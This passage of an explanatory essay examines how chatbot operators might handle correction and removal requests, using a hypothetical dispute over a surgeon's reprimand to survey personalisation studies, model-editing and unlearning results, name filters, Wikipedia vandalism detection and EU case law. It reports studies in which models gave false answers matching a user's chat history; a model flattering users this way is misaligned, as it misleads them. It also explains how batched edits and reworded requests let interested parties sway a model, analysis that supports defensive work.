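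Someone also has to set the default, because the chatbot must answer new users who have no saved memory and haven't chosen a version. If most people never change the default, whoever sets it has nearly as much power as someone who decided for everyone.

### Would facts split into rival versions?

Critics of this view fear that people would lose a common set of facts to argue about. If a chatbot fits its answers to what each user already believes, mistaken users may never find out they are wrong, and other people can't correct an answer they never see.

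Some research supports this worry. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models users' past chats along with factual questions on similar topics. The models sometimes gave false answers that matched the chats, and they became less accurate as they received more of a user's history. In a simulation where larger language models taught smaller ones, students whose teachers had a user's chat history were 10.5% less accurate on average than students whose teachers had none.

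That figure probably overstates the danger for ordinary users. The researchers chose questions that resembled the past chats, and their teachers were fairly small open models. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the teachers' instructions. The researchers told the ordinary teachers to explain things in detail, as if to a beginner, and the personalised ones to answer concisely from the chat history. Sun and colleagues also recovered much of the lost accuracy with a method that detects when a user's history is interfering with a factual answer and suppresses the history's influence.

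*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives less cause for alarm. On exam-style questions with correct answers, having personal information about the user did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with the user's false belief. Most models became less accurate when a user stated a wrong opinion, with or without personalisation.

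Personal details about the user may have more influence on answers to questions with no single correct answer. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models details such as a user's age, occupation or disability. These changed the models' reasoning on open-ended questions by a medium to large amount, even when the final answers remained plausible. Whether a reprimand from twelve years ago should put a patient off Dr Berg is an open-ended question, so a model could tell two patients the same fact but give them different advice on how much it matters.

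Defenders reply that people already get different answers depending on their country and language. Google shows different results in different countries, and Wikipedia's language editions disagree about contested subjects. In December 2017, after the United States recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital, the English and Hebrew editions called it the capital, while the Arabic edition reported this as an Israeli claim and placed the city in occupied Palestine. In 2021, editors of the Hebrew edition changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of its article on the West Bank.

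The language editions show that an encyclopedia can survive such differences. One drawback is that editors who write for one language community may face fewer opponents. The historian Shira Klein compared the English and Hebrew coverage of the Gaza war in 2024 and found that the distortions were in the Hebrew edition. The World Jewish Congress, an advocacy group, alleged in 2026 that some senior administrators of the Arabic edition dismissed neutrality as a Western concept and blocked editors who tried to introduce neutral wording.

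Personal versions of a chatbot are much harder to compare than two editions of Wikipedia, which anyone can open. ChatGPT can list the memories and files behind an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, and the list disappears when a user shares the conversation through a link. A friend who receives the former patient's conversation about Dr Berg therefore can't see which of ChatGPT's memories of the patient shaped it. Users can check what the chatbot says without memory by starting a temporary chat, but few will do this unless they already suspect a difference.

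### Separate answers about Dr Berg

A version for each country could give the surgeon most of what she wants. If she practises in the EU and a regulator there ordered the operator to remove the finding, *Google v CNIL* suggests that the order would normally cover only users in the EU. Most of her prospective patients presumably live nearby, so few of them would see the finding. But this would be perverse for readers, because it would hide the finding from people who might let her operate on them and still show it to people on other continents who will never meet her.

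Such a removal would be less useful to her because OpenAI has promised to disclose legally required omissions, so ChatGPT would have to tell users what type of information it had left out. A notice that disciplinary information is missing could frighten patients more than a dated reprimand would.

Giving different customers different versions of the model is a better compromise. A hospital considering hiring the doctor could keep the medical board's register in its own document store, even if the general chatbot leaves that information out. But patients also have a strong reason to know what is in the register, and they use the general chatbot. The operator would still need its own reviewers, a regulator or a community of editors to decide what that chatbot includes.

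The children's doctor needs the false finding removed from every version of the chatbot. If only users in her city got the correct record, a family planning to move there could still read that a medical board had reprimanded her.

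## Whether a change can be confined to the disputed fact

If the sentence about 2014 comes from a newspaper's page, deleting it is roughly like deleting one line from a file and leaving the rest unchanged. Dr Berg and her former patient both talk as if that were the case. The comparison is much less accurate if the sentence comes from the model's weights, because the numbers that produce it also help to produce answers about other people.

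All four views depend on how far a change spreads. A reviewer at OpenAI who grants the surgeon's request has weighed one person's privacy against one finding, and a change that spreads further will alter answers the reviewer never considered. A court would have the same problem and be less likely to notice it, since judges don't run the model. Nobody can read a change to the weights the way Wikipedia's editors can see exactly which words an edit replaced. Giving each customer a separate version keeps one customer's edit from damaging the others' answers, though the edit may still damage unrelated answers for that customer.

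### Which answers ought to change

An edit should change some related answers too. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France. A consistent model should then no longer place the Eiffel Tower in the capital. The paper therefore tests each edit with two sets of questions, one whose answers should change and one whose answers should stay the same.

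For the children's doctor, those two sets are easy to write. Every answer that attributes the reprimand to her should change, and every answer about the surgeon should stay. The surgeon's request is harder. If she wins, the answer to "Who is Dr Berg?" should change, and answers about other reprimanded surgeons should stay. It is less clear what should happen to the answer to "Which surgeons at this hospital has the board disciplined?" A regulator who followed *Google Spain* closely would leave that answer alone, while OpenAI's procedure would remove the finding from it. An engineer told only to "remove the 2014 finding" has to decide this part of the ruling alone.

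### The arithmetic of an edit

Researchers have a standard formula for changing a fact in a model's weights. Zheng and colleagues take it from MEMIT, an editing method that later studies use as a point of comparison. It treats certain layers of a model as a kind of lookup table. A question reaches the layer as a list of numbers called a key. The layer multiplies the key by its weights, and the result, called a value, steers the model towards an answer. To edit a fact, an engineer leaves the key alone and changes the weights so that the key leads to a different value:

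change = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

- K holds the keys of the facts that people want changed, with one column for each request.
- R is the residual, the gap between the value that would produce the requested answer and the value the layer gives now.
- Kᵀ is K turned on its side. Multiplying R by it ties each gap to the question it belongs to.
- C summarises the keys of facts the model already holds, and acts as a brake. The more heavily old facts rely on a pattern of numbers, the less the edit can change what the layer does with that pattern.
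- K Kᵀ is the same kind of summary for the new requests, and stops a pile of similar requests from overshooting.
- The ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing.

For example, if C, the key and the residual are each the single number 1, the change is 1 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1 × 1) = 0.5, so the layer moves halfway to the requested answer. If a related question that nobody complained about has a key of 0.8, its value moves by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is four fifths as far as the disputed one.

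Raising C doesn't solve this. If C is 9, the disputed answer moves by 0.1 and the related one by 0.08, so the related answer is safer only because the edit is weaker. But real keys are long lists of numbers (8,960 in one of the small models edited in *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026)), so two keys can point in different directions. If the disputed key is (1, 0) and C is 1 in both directions, the answer to a question with the key (0.8, 0.6) still moves by 0.4, but the answer to one with the key (0, 1) doesn't move at all. How well an edit can be confined therefore depends on how differently the model represents the two questions. The two doctors called Berg are close to the worst case, because a question that doesn't mention a city or a specialty gives the model little besides the name to tell them apart.

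Under the formula, merging conflicting requests into one batch works like a vote, in which each request counts once and the evidence behind it doesn't count. Suppose the chatbot takes no position on who lost the consent form. The surgeon asks for an answer that blames the anaesthetist (a residual of 1), and the anaesthetist asks for the opposite (−1). If the operator batches the two requests, the top of the fraction is 1 − 1 = 0, and nothing changes. If two of the surgeon's friends also submit her version, the batch holds three requests against one, and the answer shifts toward her version by (3 − 1) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.4.

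Real models are even closer to a plain count. When Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 requests, K Kᵀ averaged about 0.0001% of the size of C, so C, which represents the old facts, makes up nearly all of the denominator. If C is 100, three requests against one produce a change of 0.0192, and two unopposed requests produce 0.0196.

The former patient does worse in this vote than the anaesthetist because she wants the model to keep its present answer, so her residual is 0. Adding her request to the surgeon's single request reduces the change from a half to a third but can't cancel it. Nobody holding any of the four views would choose to decide this way, but an operator that fed requests straight into the formula would be doing so.

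### Several parties editing one model

Zheng and colleagues' *CollabEdit* was the first study of several parties editing one model. The parties are organisations that don't want to show each other their requests. In each round, every party edits its own copy of the model and sends the changes to a central server, which merges them.

For comparison, they also made 5,000 edits at once to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, as if one operator had collected all the requests. The edits worked on 99.26% of the facts, but the model's score on neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 83.45 to 57.20. In this kind of test, the neighbours are typically other subjects that share the old answer. If an edit changes the language that a French actress spoke, the neighbours are other people who spoke French. Dr Berg's neighbours would be other surgeons whom the board reprimanded,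 and the chatbot might drop some of their records from its answers even though they hadn't asked it to.

When ten parties made 500 edits each and the server merged them with the new method, the neighbour score was 57.12, so nearly all the damage came from the editing rather than the merging. On a second set of questions, accuracy on unrelated facts didn't fall (26.99 before the edits, 28.05 after).

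Another reason not to read too much into the 57.20 is that the settings evidently matter a great deal. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) also used MEMIT on GPT-J, with the same type of test and twice as many edits, but the neighbour score fell only from 83.5 to 73.7, less than half the earlier drop. On the newer Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, MEMIT lowered the score from 87.6 to 59.6, while a rival method, PMET, left it at 75.3.

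Zheng and colleagues then tested conflicting requests. In one example, one request says that a software function called "fpart" is for "data migration" and another says it is for "data transfer". After both edits, the model gave each answer a high probability. Across 1,000 such pairs, the answer the researchers meant to keep was ranked first only 37% of the time. They then chose one side of each conflict and reinforced it with edits about related facts. This raised the figure to 77.6%, so the model still failed to give the chosen answer in more than a fifth of cases.

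They had no way to decide on the merits, because there was "no objective standard" for which edit to keep. They suggest keeping the request that arrived first, but note elsewhere that a later edit overwrites an earlier one when the two are made in separate batches. So if the surgeon and the anaesthetist make conflicting requests, the first one wins if the operator handles both in the same batch, and otherwise the last one does. Neither of them would know which rule applied. These rules are a workable way to process requests, but they don't settle who should decide.

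These are early results on small models. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the other model in the study was smaller still.

### What has improved since

Earlier editing methods did far more damage than even these figures suggest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most methods could make only a few dozen edits before a model's general abilities suffered. After 10,000 edits made one at a time, the models answered every question with an empty string or random characters. An operator receiving thousands of requests a week could not have used such methods for a month.

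One influential improvement, AlphaEdit, starts from a large sample of facts the operator wants to keep. Before applying a change, it strips out any part that would alter the layer's output for those facts. If the sample captured everything worth keeping, the protected facts wouldn't move at all. In practice a sample is only a sample. When Sugawara and Okada used AlphaEdit to make 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model kept its earlier answer to only 64.43% of neighbouring questions. (Their score sets the unedited model at 100, so it isn't comparable with the 57.20 above.)

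Sugawara and Okada's main finding is that separate edits can do harm when merged, even if each was made carefully. They had ten parties edit separately with AlphaEdit and combined the results using Zheng and colleagues' method. Each party's change respected the protected facts almost perfectly, but about 14% of the merged change fell outside the permitted space. Compared with editing everything in one place, the success of the edits dropped by 17.39 points and the neighbour score by 4.19. The results got worse as more parties took part. A new merging rule designed for AlphaEdit recovered most of the lost success and all of the neighbour score. Still, bodies that share control of a model risk causing harm that none of them would find in its own copy. Both models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers left conflicting edits to future work.

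The most encouraging results come from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*. They noticed that the editing methods which survive longest all keep running statistics on earlier edits and use them to rescale each new one. This stops any single change from becoming too large, and makes unrelated changes less likely to pull in the same direction. Their own method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up stage and a more thorough rescaling. The table gives their results for Llama 3 after 20,000 edits, on two sets of questions:

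| Method | Requested answers, first set | Unrelated questions, first set | Unrelated questions, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 36.76 | 38.93 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 1.40 | 0.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.10 | 26.26 | 2.72 |
| UltraEdit | 90.07 | 49.51 | 67.14 |
| StableEdit | 90.61 | 48.23 | 69.24 |

StableEdit also kept working at 500,000 edits, although Llama 3 then gave the requested answer only about 72% of the time. A single edit takes about a tenth of a second.

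This is real progress, but the table doesn't quite show that the edits affected only the facts they targeted. The unedited model scores far below 100 on unrelated questions, so the score must measure agreement with a reference answer rather than with the model's own earlier answers. On the second set, the score rose from 0.26 to 69.24. Edits about other facts can hardly have taught the model all those answers, so they more likely taught it the form of answer that the test expects. That is harmless, and perhaps useful, but it means that 20,000 edits changed many answers that nobody had asked to change.

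Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had edited models write full answers and used another model to judge the meaning. Every method that changed weights did worse than a simple system that stores each correction as text and adds the relevant ones to the model's input along with the question. After a long series of AlphaEdit changes, a version of Llama trained for step-by-step reasoning gave the requested answer 46% of the time, and its score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5 to 8.0. With the text-based system, it gave the requested answer 90% of the time and its score on unrelated questions stayed at 15.5. AlphaEdit did preserve the model's mathematical ability after 100 edits, while some older methods nearly eliminated it.

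The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Both found that older methods collapse and that AlphaEdit can harm unrelated answers, and Ren and colleagues didn't test UltraEdit or StableEdit. Nobody has yet checked whether the newest methods would do as well if the models had to write full answers. Until then, an operator that can put a correction in a stored text has good reason to prefer that to changing the weights, even though looking up the text makes each answer slower. A stored text would suit the surgeon's request for a fuller statement particularly well, because the operator could add a note that gives the date of the reprimand and says there have been no later complaints, without putting any other doctor's record at risk.

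Ren and colleagues also suggest why small edits can do wide damage. A model's internal signals are strong in some directions and extremely weak in others. An edit that shifts a signal by 0.01 barely matters where the signal usually measures 1, but the same shift is ten times the size of a signal that usually measures 0.001. They define the relative change in a direction as the size of the edit's effect divided by the usual size of the signal. For ROME, an older method, larger relative changes were strongly correlated with worse scores on unrelated questions (−0.91). For AlphaEdit there was almost no correlation (0.03), so the theory fits some methods much better than others, and they call it a hypothesis. *KLOD* (2026) proposes a related mechanism, in which each edit slightly shifts the probabilities of answers it wasn't aimed at, and these shifts add up.

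### When later requests undo earlier ones

An edit can also harm people whose own requests have already been granted. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* describes a test in which researchers updated a model with a stream of changing facts, such as a company's successive chief executives, then checked facts stored earlier that the updates should not have affected. On Llama 3.1, the forgetting rate was 61.38% with MEMIT, an existing editing method, and 27.46% with the researchers' own method. In another test, old answers that an edit had apparently replaced came back after later, unrelated updates in 6.38% of cases with MEMIT and 3.71% with the new method.

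If this happened, Dr Berg would lose the benefit of winning her case because someone else's request had succeeded. No reviewer would have reconsidered her request, and she might find out only when a patient brought up 2014 again.

In the original formula, C covers only what the model knew before any editing, so it doesn't protect earlier edits. After 1,000 further rounds of editing, the success rate of the first batch fell from 99.26% to 84.58%. Zheng and colleagues partly fixed this by adding earlier edits to C as they went along, so that the formula protected those edits too. With this change, the first batch's success rate fell only to 97.32% over the same number of rounds.

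Multiple requests from the same person create a separate difficulty because they all concern the same subject. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for this case. On Llama 3.1, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. Few surgeons would request that many corrections, but a politician might.

### What unlearning does to other knowledge

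Unlearning can have worse side effects than editing, though it seems a better fit for a surgeon who wants a fact erased rather than replaced. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 forget 40 facts of general knowledge, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The crudest method, gradient ascent, trains a model to get the unwanted facts wrong. It lowered the score to 0.00 both for those facts and for the facts the model was meant to keep.

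The researchers then tried editing methods with a refusal, such as "I don't know", as the new answer. AlphaEdit brought the unwanted facts down to 0.08 and kept the others at 0.69. WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, kept the others at 0.76 but left more of the unwanted facts in place, at 0.28. AlphaEdit did more damage than gradient ascent in the second half of the experiment, which used invented contracts that the model had learned in a later round of training. It kept only 0.25 of the other knowledge, while gradient ascent kept 0.69. Which method is safer may therefore depend on the kind of fact being erased, and a disciplinary record does not closely resemble the facts in either test.

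Luo and colleagues compared editing and unlearning on a larger scale, using 13 models of between one billion and 123 billion parameters and questions on biology, economics, history and physics. Editing tended to spread to related facts, while unlearning tended to be incomplete. In open-ended tests, the rate of unwanted changes to related facts was 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and the rate of incomplete forgetting was 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning. The trade-off was smaller in larger models but still present, which matters because nearly all the other experiments used small ones.

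If these results carry over to facts about people, the choice of technique favours either the person making the request or everyone else. Editing is more likely to give the surgeon the change she asked for, but also more likely to leave strangers worse off. Unlearning is safer for strangers, but the model may still reveal the finding when a patient asks about it indirectly. A regulator that orders "erasure" without naming a technique leaves that choice to the operator.

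Jung and colleagues' method combines unlearning the old answer with inserting the new one, but this doesn't avoid the trade-off. They found that the unlearning step harmed unrelated facts, so they restricted it to the 20% of parameters most closely tied to the old answer. Even so, adding the method to PMET on Llama 3 raised the edit success score from 90.5 to 92.4 but lowered the neighbour score from 75.3 to 73.3.

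Removing some people's data can also expose other people. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied an attack that works out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. When they removed the examples most exposed to the attack and trained new models without them, other examples that had been safe became exposed. An unusual record is partly hidden by even more unusual ones, and it stands out once they are gone. The models only classified images, so the finding doesn't show that a chatbot would start revealing other surgeons' reprimands. But retraining without the data is the cleanest form of removal, and even that can affect the privacy of people who made no request.

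### Filters and the wrong Dr Berg

An output filter avoids all this damage because it leaves the weights alone, but it has side effects that depend on what it matches. A filter that blocks "Dr Berg" only when "reprimand" appears nearby would block less than one that blocks the name outright, but it would still block the sentence "The board has never reprimanded Dr Berg, the children's doctor", which would clear her. It would also let through an answer that mentioned an official warning to a surgeon of that name.

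ChatGPT's filter on the name "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name. It also protected privacy poorly, because people could discover a blocked name by noticing where the chatbot stopped mid-response.

If a model's answers about one person look statistically odd, an outsider may be able to infer that the person asked for removal. CNIL therefore prefers general rules, such as replacing all names with pseudonyms, to a blacklist. Where such rules won't work, it accepts a blacklist but wants the operator to keep the list secure and check how much it changes the overall pattern of the model's answers.

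A chatbot that people use to look up surgeons needs names, so its operator will often end up using the blacklist. The list can at least identify people by more than a name. The surgeon's entry could include her city, her specialty and the year of the finding, and the filter could act only when a draft answer was clearly about her. If a question gave too little detail to tell the two doctors apart, the chatbot could ask which one the user meant. This would take more computing than matching a name, but it would keep the filter from affecting answers about the children's doctor.

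CNIL also points out that the strongest filters are part of the system around a model, not the model itself. Another company that builds a product on the same model therefore doesn't get the filter automatically, and CNIL expects the model's provider to supply the means to apply one. A filter can thus be too broad and too narrow at once, hiding every Dr Berg from one chatbot's users while another chatbot built on the same model still mentions the reprimand.

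In November 2025, Google withdrew its Gemma models from AI Studio, a website for trying out models, after US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said it had never meant people to use Gemma there for factual questions. The response was too broad, because AI Studio users lost all access to Gemma over one false story. It also left the weights that had produced the story unchanged, and developers could still use them through Google's programming interface.

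## Whether the decider can tell false and abusive requests from sound ones

Even an operator that could change one fact without affecting any other would have to know which requests are justified. The surgeon and the children's doctor might fill in almost the same form, each asking that the chatbot stop linking her to a reprimand. The chatbot's statement is true of only one of them, and a reviewer can't tell which from the wording of the requests alone.

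Some people who make false requests are honestly mistaken, as the surgeon would be if she remembered the reprimand as a warning and asked for a correction. Others leave things out because they have something to gain. The surgeon might send the page of the board's decision that praises her record and leave out the page that finds against her. A firm or political group might also organise abuse by sending many requests, sometimes under false names.

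The board's full decision would clear up an honest mistake, but a reviewer is less likely to notice a missing page unless someone who disagrees with the surgeon also sees the request. Organised abuse that can't be detected in any single request can be obvious in a batch of 200. A decider can therefore be good at catching one of these problems and bad at catching another. Motive is also a poor guide to whether a request is accurate, since the children's doctor has as much to gain as the surgeon and is right.

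### How much damage Wikipedia's readers saw

Wikipedia's page histories let researchers measure the abuse and the repairs. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) examined 57.6 million versions of articles from September 2002 to October 2006. They counted a version as damaged if an editor later restored an earlier one with a comment that suggested a repair, such as "revert vandalism". They estimated how many people had seen the damage by combining a sample of Wikipedia's server logs with older traffic figures.

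About 5% of the versions were damaged. Editors repaired 42% of the incidents within one estimated view, so practically nobody saw them. But 11% lasted more than 100 views, and 1,260 lasted more than 10,000. Over the whole period, a reader opening an article had about a 1 in 270 chance of finding it damaged. By October 2006 the chance had risen to about 1 in 150, although its steep growth had stopped that summer, around the time editors began to use repair bots widely.

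In early 2006, somebody deleted the entire text of the Wikipedia article "Message". It stayed blank for 35 hours, and people opened it an estimated 120,000 times in that period, partly because it was Google's top result for the word. Hardly anyone edited that article, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edit it. The problem is more extreme with a chatbot, because none of its readers can repair its answers.

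These figures are rough. Three judges checked 676 reverted versions by hand and found that the method had caught 62% of the damaged ones, and that 23% of the versions it labelled as damaged were fine. The method also couldn't count lies that nobody noticed.

The judges' disagreements are more revealing than the totals. Even with written guidelines and a practice round, they differed so much about editors' intentions that the researchers stopped trying to separate deliberate vandalism from other damage. The judges also often disagreed about what was false. At least one judge saw misinformation in 126 incidents, but all three agreed on only 28. For spam, all three agreed on 25 out of 34.

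One error was in an article about Japanese custom, where an editor had changed the translation of a word from "inside" to "house". Both translations are correct, but only "inside" made sense there, and the editor presumably meant well. A reviewer of requests would need similar specialist knowledge to see why a small change to a surgeon's record mattered.

### What automatic detectors catch

Wikidata is a volunteer-edited database that Wikipedia, search engines and voice assistants draw on. It stores facts as triples, much like those researchers use to edit models, and a bad edit to it can spread much as a bad edit to a model can. In 2017, a vandal listed the pop song "Despacito" as Bulgaria's national anthem, and iPhones gave that answer to people who asked, as Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) recount in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*.

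Known vandalism is rarer on Wikidata than on Wikipedia. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017*, put it at about 0.2% of edits, against 7% in samples of Wikipedia edits that paid workers had checked. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017) gives 0.1% to 0.2%, when people were making more than 6,000 edits an hour. Someone checking edits at random would have to read 500 to 1,000 on average to find a malicious one.

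The true rate is probably higher. Heindorf and colleagues collected 82 million edits and labelled as vandalism the roughly 200,000 that trusted editors had undone with a special tool. A manual check suggested that 86% of these were vandalism, but the researchers also estimated that the labels missed some 800,000 malicious edits. If so, the tool's users had caught fewer than one in five malicious edits, though other editors may have repaired some of the rest without it.

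The researchers then ran a contest, the WSDM Cup, in which five teams submitted detectors. Each detector received two months of edits in order and had to score them almost as they arrived, as it would in real use. The winner gave a randomly chosen malicious edit a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one 94.7% of the time. At the standard cut-off, 68% of the edits it flagged were malicious, but it caught only 26% of the vandalism. Another team's detector caught 77%, but only about one in 90 of the edits it flagged was malicious.

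The winner also classified 99.91% of all edits correctly, but only about 0.1% of the edits in the test were malicious, so a program that approved everything would have been correct on about 99.89% of them. An operator that advertised the accuracy of its abuse screen without saying how common abuse was would tell people almost nothing.

Vandalism detectors did best on labels and descriptions, where vandals tend to insert swear words or nonsense, and worse on the facts themselves, where they insert plausible falsehoods. They also did far worse on edits by registered users than on edits by anonymous ones. Software that screens requests will probably follow the same pattern. It should easily spot insults or a hundred copies of one letter, but a real person's calm request with one false date will be much harder to catch.

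Detection has improved since the contest. Trokhymovych and colleagues built a detector that turns every change, including changes to triples, into text for a small language model trained in about 100 languages. A second program combines the model's output with information about the editor and the edit. To find 99% of the vandalism, volunteers would have to review 29% of edits with this system, compared with 55% with ORES, the tool Wikidata was using. The researchers want people to keep making the final decision.

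Their test was easier than real use in one respect. They used reverted edits as examples of vandalism, but removed cases where people had undone their own work or fought an edit war, because software couldn't determine which side of an edit war had acted in good faith. These cases made up 57.7% of the reverted edits. The detector therefore wasn't trained on the disputes most like the one between the surgeon and her former patient.

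Even an experienced human editor, asked to judge 1,000 edits as "Keep", "Revert" or "Not Sure", chose "Not Sure" for 245. The researchers chose edits from across the whole range of risk scores, so the sample had more doubtful cases than an editor would normally see. They left those 245 out when they scored the detectors, but a company handling real requests would have to decide the doubtful ones too.

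Screening also risks treating newcomers as suspects. The new detector flags anonymous editors' changes at 4.4 times the rate of registered users' changes, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. Some difference is reasonable because anonymous editors vandalise more. A version that ignored who had made the edit had a ratio of 2.1 but performed worse overall. Most people who ask a chatbot's operator for a correction will be doing so for the first time, so an operator that relied on their track record would have little evidence to judge them by and might distrust nearly all of them.

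Wikimedia's engineers planned to start using the new detector in 2025–26, according to *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal* on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where they track their work. They have since added risk scores to Wikidata items in one of their data feeds, according to *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata* on the same site. An AI company that takes facts from such a feed could hold back risky edits until volunteers have checked them.

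How strict a detector should be depends on what happens to the edits it flags. Wikipedia's Automoderator undoes edits automatically, so it has to be cautious, and engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator estimated its false positive rate at about 1%. A separate analysis of about 3.4 million German Wikipedia edits, also on Phabricator, used a threshold that flagged 15% of the edits nobody had reverted. That rate would be far too high if software undid every flagged edit, but it may be acceptable if a person just reviews them.

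### Why a good screen still flags honest people

Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests, 5% of them abusive, and uses a screen that catches 90% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented, and they favor the screen.

| | Abusive | Not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

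More than half of the 925 flagged requests come from people who did nothing wrong. This happens because there are 19 times as many honest requesters as abusers, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of people. In general, if p is the share of requests that are abusive, c the share of those that the screen catches, and f the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged requests that are abusive = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

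In this example, about 49% of flagged requests are abusive (0.045 ÷ 0.0925). If only 0.5% of all requests were abusive, the same screen would flag about 543 requests, of which 45, or 8%, would be abusive.

The screen is still useful because it lets reviewers concentrate on 925 requests instead of 10,000. But an operator that refused every flagged request would turn away 475 people with sound requests without considering their cases. European law lets an operator refuse a request as manifestly unfounded or excessive only if it can prove that the request is unfounded or excessive to that degree. A flag is weak evidence of that, because about half of the flagged requests are sound.

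The 50 abusive requests that pass the screen may do more harm than the 475 false alarms, because each one could change what the model tells everyone. Some of the 9,025 honest requests that pass are also mistaken. The screen checks only for abuse, so a surgeon who sincerely misremembers her reprimand would pass it.

The example also assumes that abusers don't learn from earlier requests. Grokipedia's reviewer rejected one suggestion and then accepted it when it was reworded, and a firm paid to send requests would soon find out which wording works.

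### What Wikipedia did about organised editing

The Arbitration Committee has dealt with two long-running conflicts that show what it takes to recognise a campaign. One concerned the Church of Scientology, which editors had been fighting over whether to call a religion or a cult since at least 2005. In 2007, a tool called WikiScanner matched anonymous edits to the organisations whose networks they came from, and linked 170 edits made between 2003 and 2007 to the Church's computers. Some removed criticism of the Church, and others added links to affiliated groups. The tool's creator pointed out that a match shows only that someone with access to the network made the edit.

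The committee's fourth Scientology case in about four years involved more than 400 articles. Administrators presented evidence that people had used several accounts on Church computers to promote the organisation. One of these editors admitted editing from there and promised to continue, from public computers if necessary. In May 2009, after six months, the committee voted ten to one to block every IP address that the Church or its associates owned or operated. Individuals could apply for an exemption. The committee also banned many of the Church's critics because it found that both sides had "gamed policy" and that articles about living people had suffered most. The Church denied running an organised campaign.

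The block was workable because it let the committee act without ruling on whether each edit was true, but it was crude. A Scientologist who wanted to correct a wrong date had to ask permission first, while the man who had promised to carry on could still edit from a library. The committee lifted the block in January 2022.

People on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict have organised to edit Wikipedia. In 2008, leaked emails appeared to show that CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog, was planning a campaign in which volunteers would edit unrelated articles until other editors elected them administrators, then use their powers to favour pro-Israel editors. At least five editors received lifetime bans. The plan shows the risk of relying on track records, because the volunteers were meant to build good ones and then exploit them.

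In 2024, a press investigation reported that members of the coalition Tech for Palestine were using the chat service Discord to coordinate their editing. They made 260 edits to 114 articles, by a conservative estimate. That December, the committee banned two pro-Palestinian editors indefinitely and restricted three others for canvassing, which means alerting selected editors to a discussion to sway its result.

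The committee also limits who can edit articles about the conflict. Under rules it first set in 2008 and later expanded, editors need more than 500 edits and at least 30 days' experience, and may undo others' work on these articles only once a day. In January 2025, it barred eight editors from the topic and introduced a restriction under which sanctioned editors can make no more than a third of their edits on the topic.

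These measures make a campaign take a lot of work. Someone who opens ten false accounts has to make more than 5,000 edits before all ten can change the article about a disputed border. A chatbot's operator might do well to copy the idea for the valley that two countries claim, and give little weight to complaints or ratings from new accounts. But it would be a bad rule for Dr Berg's case, because neither doctor is likely to make 500 edits to anything.

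### Disputed truth in *TU and RE v Google*

Under European law, the assessment of a request starts with the requester's evidence and depends less on conduct. In the leading case, two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model and, they said, contained false claims. They also asked Google to stop showing thumbnails of one article's photographs of them with luxury cars, a helicopter and a plane.

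The New York publisher said its purpose was to prevent fraud. Other publications had accused it of trying to blackmail companies by printing negative reports and then offering to delete them for money. It may therefore have had a reason to print false criticism, though the managers had an obvious reason to want even accurate criticism hidden. Google refused the request, arguing that it didn't know whether the articles were accurate.

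The managers sued in 2015 and lost in two German courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether people in their position should first get at least a provisional ruling against the publisher, if they reasonably could. In December 2022, the EU court answered that they didn't have to. Its press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-460/20* (2022), sets out what each side has to do.

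The requester must show that the information, or a part of it that is "not of minor importance", is manifestly inaccurate. She only has to provide evidence she can reasonably be expected to find. If that evidence is sufficient, the search engine must remove the link, and the public's right to information no longer counts against her, because that right doesn't cover false information.

The search engine has to consider all the interests involved, but it needn't look for facts that the requester hasn't supplied or organise a debate with the publisher. It may refuse the request if the requester's evidence doesn't make the inaccuracy obvious and no court has found against the publisher. She can then go to a regulator or court, which can carry out its own checks. Once the search engine learns of such proceedings, it has to add a warning about them to its results.

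The Court gave a sensible reason for not making search engines investigate. An operator that had to establish the truth of every disputed article might routinely remove articles to avoid the work, and the public would lose information it needs. The same reason makes OpenAI's policy of not investigating disputed facts look much more defensible.

Ulgen (2023), in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)*, objects that the Court set a high burden of proof without explaining how someone could meet it, so search engines have to interpret it for themselves. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had wanted search engines to hear the publisher's side where possible. Ulgen also notes that the Court didn't consider the right to restriction, which could have stopped the harm while somebody checked the facts.

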